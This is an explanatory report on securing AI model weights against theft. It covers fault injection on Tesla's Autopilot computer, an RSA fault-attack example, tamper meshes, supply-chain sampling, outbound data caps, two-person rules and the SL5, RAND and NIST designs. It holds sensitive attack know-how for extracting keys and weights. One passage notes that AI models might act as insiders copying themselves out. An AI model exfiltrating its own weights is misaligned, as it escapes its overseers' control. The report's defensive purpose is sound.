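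Attackers can cause a fault, a deliberate error in a computation, with laser pulses or by briefly lowering the supply voltage. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, so the chip may store a result before its circuits have finished computing it, or skip an instruction. *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024) notes that voltage faults cannot be aimed at one part of a chip and require direct access to its power supply. Researchers used voltage faults from the late 1990s to get round the security checks on smart cards, including the cards in pay-TV boxes.

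A fault can also reveal a key by producing a wrong answer. To sign a message quickly with RSA, a chip often computes the signature separately for each of two secret primes and combines the results. Suppose the primes are 5 and 11, so the public number is 55, and the correct signature is 18. If a fault spoils only the calculation for 5, the chip might output 29. The difference between the two signatures is 11, one of the secret primes. With real keys, the attacker recovers the prime by finding the largest number that divides both the difference and the public number, which takes a computer an instant. A chip can prevent this by checking each signature before releasing it.

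Attackers can induce some faults without physical contact. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes an attack in which software on the host sets a graphics chip's voltage and frequency outside the specified range, causing random errors. The same survey notes that trained neural networks tolerate errors much better than encryption does. Faults are therefore most useful to a weight thief when they target the keys and start-up checks that protect the model.

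### Getting at the weight key in a Tesla

In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues used voltage faults to attack the fourth generation of Tesla's Autopilot computer, which runs the neural networks behind the car's driver assistance. They worked on the circuit board at a workbench and removed components from it, so the attack requires possession of the computer and some skill with electronics.

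When the computer starts, its security processor reads a certificate from a memory chip and compares the certificate's hash with one fixed in the processor. If they match, the processor accepts software signed under that certificate. The researchers substituted their own certificate and lowered the processor's voltage at the moment of the comparison. The start-up usually failed, but sometimes the processor accepted their certificate and ran their software.

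The attack succeeded 292 times in 60,083 attempts on the one chip tested. At about 33 attempts a second, that took half an hour, or one success every six seconds on average. The attack was mostly the same as the one on the previous generation, and the researchers found no new protections against it. *Back in the Driver's Seat*, a 2023 talk at the CCC hacker conference in Germany, describes how the earlier attack extracted code, user data and the key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers.

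Tesla's car downloads the weights encrypted, and they stay in the AI processor's protected memory after decryption. But the key that decrypts them passes through the ordinary memory of another processor on the chip, where software can read it. Kühnapfel and colleagues list this weight key among the secrets that an attacker can extract, along with the key that identifies the board. They did not show decrypted weights, but anyone with the weight key and the matching encrypted file could produce them.

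The chip's root keys appear not to have been compromised. The researchers recommend handling keys in key slots, which are registers that an encryption circuit can use but software can't read. With key slots, an attacker who controlled the software could not have copied the key, but might still have been able to use the circuit to decrypt data.

Repeating the start-up check would also help. Suppose an attacker gets past a single check once in 206 attempts. If the attacker has to defeat two independent checks in the same start-up, an attempt works about once in 42,000 times. At the same speed, each added check multiplies the average wait by 206, from six seconds with one check to 21 minutes with two, three days with three and 1.7 years with four. In practice the checks may not be independent, and an attacker could improve the odds, so the waits could be shorter.

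Kühnapfel and colleagues also see benefits in access to the computer, because it lets outsiders investigate crashes and look for privacy violations and safety flaws. A manufacturer that locks out thieves also locks out these investigators, unless it gives them another way in.

### Why an accelerator is harder to wrap

Keeping the weight key in a key slot does not protect the weights once the accelerator has decrypted them. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 Standard therefore requires tamper protection wherever secret data is unencrypted, including the compute cores and the accelerator's memory. It leaves the choice of mechanism to each organisation and mentions erasure as one possible response. The draft also lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

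Putting an accelerator inside something like IBM's mesh raises several problems, starting with heat. IBM's *4767 PCIe Installation*, the manual for an older security card, gives a maximum power draw of about 23 watts. Nvidia's H100 can draw 700, and newer accelerators a kilowatt or more. The temperature difference across a protective layer is

ΔT = P · d / (k · A)

where P is the power, d the layer's thickness, k its thermal conductivity and A its area. Take a layer of resin 1 mm thick, with a conductivity of 1 watt per metre per degree and an area of 100 square centimetres. The security card's heat would make one side about 2°C hotter than the other. The H100's would make it 70°C hotter, which would probably make the chip overheat. Coolant can carry the heat out instead, but each pipe is then an opening that the mesh has to guard. A sensor that treats sudden temperature changes as an attack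 might also go off when the chip goes from idle to full load.

Accelerators also have far more memory to erase than the IBM card, which has to clear only a small store of keys. A Blackwell B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, and overwriting all of it would take tens of milliseconds even at several terabytes a second. The chip would have to keep working during that time while someone attacked it. Encrypting the memory with a temporary key would be better, since the chip would then have to erase only the key. The registers would still hold unencrypted weights, but only a small part of the model at a time.

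Accelerators also need far more connections than a security card, including fast links to dozens of other accelerators. Because they break down, a protected boundary around a whole rack has to be crossed by technicians whenever they replace a part. A boundary around each chip avoids that but leaves much less space for cooling and connections.

False alarms need not do as much harm as they do on IBM's card, because the weights on an accelerator are only a copy and can be reloaded in seconds. After an alarm, the chip could erase the weights and refuse to load them again until the owner has inspected it. The permanent identity key is harder to replace, so if the chip erased that too, a false alarm from a loose cable or a failed pump would be expensive.

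Much of this has yet to be proved in hardware. MIRI's unbuilt design encloses whole racks, which avoids having to cool each chip through a mesh. MIRI recommends building a prototype and attacking it before anyone relies on the design. In the meantime, data centres rely on guarded rooms for the protection an enclosure would provide.

### Hardware altered before it arrives

A mesh cannot detect changes made before it was switched on. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing could install a back door that bypasses every other protection. They want chip makers to use anti-tamper measures from design onwards, and buyers to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards.

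Opening a server to inspect it may reveal an undeclared drive or an interposer on the memory, but takes the machine out of service. An X-ray can show a component that does not belong when compared with an X-ray of a unit known to be good, and manufacturers already check for counterfeit parts this way. An ordinary X-ray would probably miss a subtle change to a few transistors. Finding such a change could mean taking the chip apart layer by layer, which destroys it, and even then MIRI is unsure whether the inspector or the attacker has the advantage.

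Thorough inspection is expensive or destructive, so buyers usually have to inspect a sample. MIRI's formula for inspections, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also applies to deliveries. It gives the chance of finding at least one altered unit when a fraction p of units are altered and the buyer inspects n at random. If 5% are altered, inspecting 20 units gives a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one.

| Share of units altered | Chance that 20 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
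|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

If 5% of units have been altered and the inspection method misses an alteration half the time, inspecting 20 units will find an altered one only about 40% of the time. The buyer also has to choose the units at random after delivery, since a dishonest supplier would offer unaltered ones.

Sampling works best against widespread tampering, such as a supplier that fits counterfeit parts to save money. A spy who wants weights may need to alter only one server. Against that attacker, it makes more sense to X-ray every unit of the few components that handle keys and use destructive tests only on a sample.

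Buyers can also reduce the risk by choosing their suppliers carefully. The draft SL5 Standard recommends lists of approved suppliers and manufacturers. It also mentions the US government's Trusted Foundry programme for secure chip production, but private companies can use the programme only if they have government contracts. For the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings, the draft requires at least two in series from different suppliers, each certified to FIPS 140-3 level 3 or higher. An attacker who tampers with one supplier's device would still have to get past the other's encryption. This method is harder to apply to accelerators, because each accelerator in the series would need the unencrypted weights.

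### When the attacker owns the device

An owner can leave a phone or robot switched off on a bench for months, and an alarm that runs only while the device is on gives no protection during that time. A battery-powered mesh can detect tampering even when the device is off. Cars and large robots have room for one, and it could surround just the part that holds the keys. The cost is probably too high for a cheap camera.

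Even if a device has a good mesh, an attacker can buy more devices and try again. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time and every failed attack destroys the device's keys. By the sampling formula, an attacker who buys 20 devices has a 64% chance of opening at least one, and needs only one. At $2,000 each, the attacker spends at most $40,000 on devices, plus the cost of equipment and labour.

The manufacturer can make each attack less likely to succeed. At a success rate of 0.1% per device, an attacker would need 2,995 devices, costing about $6 million, for a 95% chance of at least one success. This calculation assumes a fixed success rate, but attackers improve with practice and can rehearse on devices whose keys are already gone. If a server regularly renews the device's keys, the manufacturer could stop the device from loading the model after detecting an attack, but this would not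 protect weights already copied.

The manufacturer can also limit what can be stolen from the device by installing a smaller model on it and running the most capable one on its own servers, if the product can tolerate the delay and the loss of service when the connection drops. A robot that has to react in milliseconds needs at least some of its weights on board, and its maker should expect a determined owner to extract them eventually.

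## Shielding, cryptography and access control compared

A robot's maker has to rely on protected keys and tamper response, because the robot operates without guards or a shielded room. A data centre's owner can combine every kind of protection, but each works against only some attacks.

The table grades six measures against seven attacks on a data centre. "Stops" means a well-built version should defeat even a well-funded attacker. "Slows" means the measure adds cost or time, or blocks only some attackers. Access control covers doors, badges, PINs, guards and rules about who may be in the room. Where nobody has tested a measure against an attack, the grade is a judgement.

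| Attack | Shielding and filters | Leak-reducing computation | Secure enclaves | Tamper response | Access control | Caps on outbound data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the chip | No effect | Slows | No effect | Slows | Slows | No effect |
| Antenna metres away | Stops | Slows | No effect | No effect | Slows | No effect |
| Listening on the power line | Slows | Slows | No effect | No effect | Slows | No effect |
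| Badge relay | Slows | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops | No effect |
| Bus interposer | No effect | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Stolen server | No effect | Slows | Stops | Slows | Slows | No effect |
| Insider using their own access | No effect | No effect | Slows | No effect | Slows | Slows |

Only three of the 42 entries are "stops", and each is conditional. Shielding stops an attacker with an antenna only while the seams and doors stay tight. On the power line it only slows the attacker, because a filter that passes mains current also passes slow changes in the machine's load.

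A room's shielding does not affect a badge relay, so that entry reflects only the opaque sleeve. Access control stops the relay if the door also requires a PIN that the attackers haven't seen.

Enclaves protect the weights on a stolen server only if the owner notices the theft. The memory keys are lost when the server loses power, and the storage key stays with the key service, so the thief has at most an encrypted disk. But the server still contains the key that signs its attestation reports, and the thief can use that key to request the storage key unless the owner first removes the server from the list of approved machines.

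The outbound cap gives some protection against a bus interposer because a thief who uses one to get the storage key still needs the encrypted file. The cap helps only if every copy of the file is behind it. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the encrypted file is in ordinary cloud storage, which a cap around the machines that run the model would not cover.

Caps look weak in the table mainly because most of these attacks bypass the network. Caps mainly target remote hackers, whom the table omits, and insiders who copy files at a keyboard.

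### Where each kind of protection runs out

Shielding reduces the distance from which an attacker can pick up a machine's signals, but it does not stop a technician who has the rack door open. A good shield therefore mostly limits attacks to people who can get close to the hardware. An intelligence service that can no longer listen from across the street has to get someone into the room.

Cryptography protects data while it is stored or moving, but the multipliers need the weights unencrypted. It also fails when keys leak, which is how researchers attacked security keys, server enclaves and Tesla's computer without breaking a cipher.

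Access control fails when the attacker has permission. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) described an engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google. The owner of a phone or robot is an extreme case because they are entitled to be alone with the machine.

### When the mathematics fails

Defenders usually treat standard cryptography as the one component that won't break. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are mathematical, pose no immediate threat to the public, and are absent from NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms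 designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

The post-quantum standards replace the public-key algorithms that machines use to agree on keys and sign messages, so the weaknesses are probably in algorithms of that kind. The weights file is normally encrypted with AES, a different kind of algorithm. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a new attack on AES, but the attack works only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher and affects no system in use.

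If that reading is right, the encrypted file would stay unreadable while the protections around it failed. A key service sends the storage key encrypted under the enclave's public key, and an eavesdropper who recorded that message might be able to decrypt it. Attestation reports, approved software and login keys all depend on signatures, so an attacker who could forge signatures might defeat all three at once.

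The same problem affects the pair of encryption devices that Thiergart and colleagues require on links between buildings. Using two suppliers doesn't help if both devices rely on the same flawed algorithm. Steel walls, guards and a hardware limit on outgoing data don't depend on the algorithm.

Systems that move to the new standards may need to change algorithms again. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The attack falls far short of breaking either standard, and the December statement calls the two findings unrelated. But it supports Otto's (2026) conclusion, in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, that readiness should be measured by agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly,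 rather than by faith in any single algorithm.

### Capping what can leave

Model weights are large, so limiting how fast data can leave a network makes them slower to steal. The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts every machine that handles the most sensitive weights into a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside one building (not a secure enclave, despite the name). Hardware at the boundary enforces the limit regardless of what the software inside does or whether anyone notices a theft.

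The cap works only if the useful output is much smaller than the model. Suppose a data centre sends out a million tokens a second. At about four characters per token, plain text needs 32 million bits a second. With a cap at that rate, a thief who used all of it could copy a 1.56 TB model in four and a half days.

Compressing the answers allows a tighter cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, shrank answers to about 3% of their original size by having a model rewrite them concisely and then compressing the text. Lowering the cap by the same factor would lengthen the theft to about 150 days.

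In another experiment, a small model outside the boundary asks a stronger one inside ten yes-or-no questions about the small model's draft answer, so only ten bits have to cross. This closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the models on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But much of the gain seems to have come from the extra thinking. When the small model answered its own questions, it did as well or better on three of the eight benchmarks, and only slightly worse on several others.

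Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief willing to repair a damaged copy with further training could also shrink the weights 16 to 100 times, which would cut a theft from months to days. Their compression tests used small models, and a file already stored at four bits per weight can't be compressed as much. But shrinking 16-bit weights 16 times leaves one bit per weight, a quarter of the size of a four-bit file, so the 150 days could become about 38. A defender should therefore base the cap on the smallest copy worth stealing rather than the size of the stored file.

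A thief could also disguise weights as ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's outputs for hidden data and requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request.

Companies have begun to cap outbound traffic. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it described preliminary limits as one of more than 100 security controls. It expected to tighten them until an attacker who had already compromised its systems would struggle to copy the weights undetected. Setting the limits also required the company to learn how data was leaving its systems. The draft SL5 Standard goes further by making the cap physical, but it does not yet specify a number.

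The draft suggests several ways to work within a low limit. Machines that need a lot of data can sit inside the boundary. The model's intermediate reasoning can stay there too, so that only the final answer leaves. For research, the strong model could send out a plan for weaker models to carry out. Training one model across several sites is much harder because the sites constantly exchange large amounts of data, and the draft concedes that this may be infeasible.

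No practical cap on outgoing data protects a key, because any limit loose enough for useful answers lets 256 bits through almost instantly. A cap also doesn't protect research ideas, which, as Thiergart pointed out, can be a couple of lines of code, and it doesn't limit what someone carries out by hand. The draft sends transfers above the limit on encrypted physical media, so security also depends on the people who handle those drives.

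### Two doors and two people

An entry vestibule, or mantrap, is a small space between two interlocking doors. The second door opens only after the first has closed and the person inside has proved who they are. The draft SL5 Standard requires a vestibule at every entrance and exit of the protected rooms, with sensors that detect a second person passing through. These measures stop tailgating, where an intruder follows an employee through an open door, and make a borrowed badge less useful.

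Two-person rules apply to both rooms and commands. Two people with the highest clearance must be present in the rooms at all times, and anyone else, including a vendor's engineer, needs a continuous escort and a log of what they do. Two people must also approve any command that touches the weights or their keys. Software can enforce this by splitting a key into shares so that neither person can use it alone.

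Under the two-person rule, an insider attack needs two recruits instead of one. Rotating the pairs at random also stops two recruits from choosing when they work together. Suppose 50 people are cleared, two of them work for a foreign intelligence service, and a computer picks one random pair a day. There are 1,225 possible pairs, so the two have about a one in four chance of sharing a shift at least once in a year. If staff could choose their own partners, the two could be sure of sharing one.

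A second person also helps only if they understand what they are watching. Someone who can't tell an interposer from a replacement memory module won't stop a colleague from installing an interposer.

Alarms cover the times when nobody should be there. Under the ICD 705 rules adopted in the draft, guards have 5 minutes to respond where secret material is in the open, and 15 where it is locked in approved containers. A running rack presumably counts as open. The shorter limit matters because the TEE.fail memory tap is estimated to take about 15 minutes.

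Both kinds of rule depend on vetting. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of staff clearance, from basic checks to interviews with candidates and their references. They list as an open question whether private companies can vet well enough without government help. They also count AI models as possible insiders that might try to copy themselves out, which a cap on outbound data can hinder but a vestibule cannot.

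### A frontier data centre

If a foreign intelligence service wanted a model from a data centre built to the draft SL5 Standard, the shield and power filters would limit what it could learn from outside to roughly how busy the machines are, so it would recruit a technician.

A technician with a genuine badge can pass through the vestibule, but a second cleared person watches the work inside. If that person is distracted, the technician could fit an interposer to a server's memory and extract the key that signs the server's attestation reports. The attacker could then use a forged report to request the storage key, but only from inside, because the network has no outside connection. If the request succeeds, the attacker still has to get the file out. The transfer cap would make that take weeks or months over the network, so it would be faster to carry a drive out through the vestibule in a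 pocket.

Access control matters most of the three, because shielding doesn't help once an attacker is inside the shielded area, and an enclave's memory encryption can fail against someone who has a few minutes alone with the server. A cap on outbound data is the best fallback, because it still works if staff are corrupt or the cryptography is broken. But it doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, which only searches and a second person watching can catch.

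Leak-reducing computation matters least, except in the security modules that hold keys, because slowing every calculation would cost far more than another guard.

### A robot sold with its model on board

The same service, or a competitor, can buy a robot, switch it off and open it on a bench. It can then remove the metal covers over the chips with no guard or second person present. A cap on the robot's network connection doesn't prevent this, because the owner can reach the memory directly.

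The remaining protections are cryptography and tamper response. If the stored weights are encrypted, a device owner who copies the memory chip gets an unreadable file and has to attack the key instead. Key slots, repeated start-up checks, a masked encryption circuit and a battery-powered tamper mesh all make that harder. If these protections work, the owner has to probe the multipliers, which is a far slower way to get the weights.

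The security of the weights on a robot therefore depends almost entirely on protecting the key. An attacker who gets the key to weights in a data centre still needs the file, but the robot's owner already has it, so the maker's main way to limit the damage is still to choose carefully which model to put on the robot.

The maker also has to choose cryptography that will outlast the robot. MeriTalk reports the NSA's warning that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The warning concerns national security systems, but a robot that stays in use for ten years has the same problem. If someone breaks the signature algorithm used in its start-up check, an owner could sign their own software, and no download would change a check fixed in the chip. The NSA's advice to use quantum-resistant signatures from the start, and to leave spare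 memory and processing power for a later change, also suits robots.

### How the official designs combine layers

The draft SL5 Standard is the fullest attempt to combine shielding, cryptography and access control. The non-profit task force behind it includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force wants companies to be able to switch the protections on within six months of deciding to. The draft adds requirements to NIST's catalogue of security controls.

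The design's layers are nested. The protected network has no connection to any outside network, and all its machines are in shielded, guarded rooms. Inside that network, the Weight Enclaves run only software that people have tested and signed. Researchers, and AI models writing their own experiments, work outside the Weight Enclaves. This arrangement suits a company using its best models internally for research, but it doesn't allow a public service. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open problem whether models could be served to users at SL5 at all.

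RAND answered part of that question in August 2026 with a design for data centres that only run finished models. It divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers mathematically verify the protocols between the parts, which is feasible because each part does as little as possible. In March, a RAND researcher and a co-author had made similar choices in their slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026): fixed software, no networking, a service that tolerates delays, and very few people on site.

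To limit the risk from insiders, the draft SL5 Standard has people in the rooms watch each other, while Comer and Young's design removes most of the people. This leaves fewer people to watch, but the owner can no longer change software often or make repairs quickly. RAND recommends this design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, where users are more likely to accept those limits.

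NIST's draft by Guo and Tomlinson is narrower. It covers the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a parallel effort. It lists limits on outbound data as an option for some high-security sites. It also says confidential computing keeps data isolated even from the data centre's operator, a claim that attacks on memory buses have shown to be too strong. The draft is voluntary, but in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein notes that earlier NIST publications have become conditions of government contracts and says this one may too.

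The Foundation for American Innovation accepts the existing standards but considers them written for other kinds of building. It criticizes them for neglecting emissions and for specifying too little about who may access checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that engineers save during a long training run in case something fails. It recommends adding AI-specific requirements to a proven catalogue, as the draft SL5 Standard does. A company that follows only NIST's current draft would get advice on its gateways, firmware and logs, but would have to decide for itself about wall shielding, power-line protection and whether to require a second person in the room.
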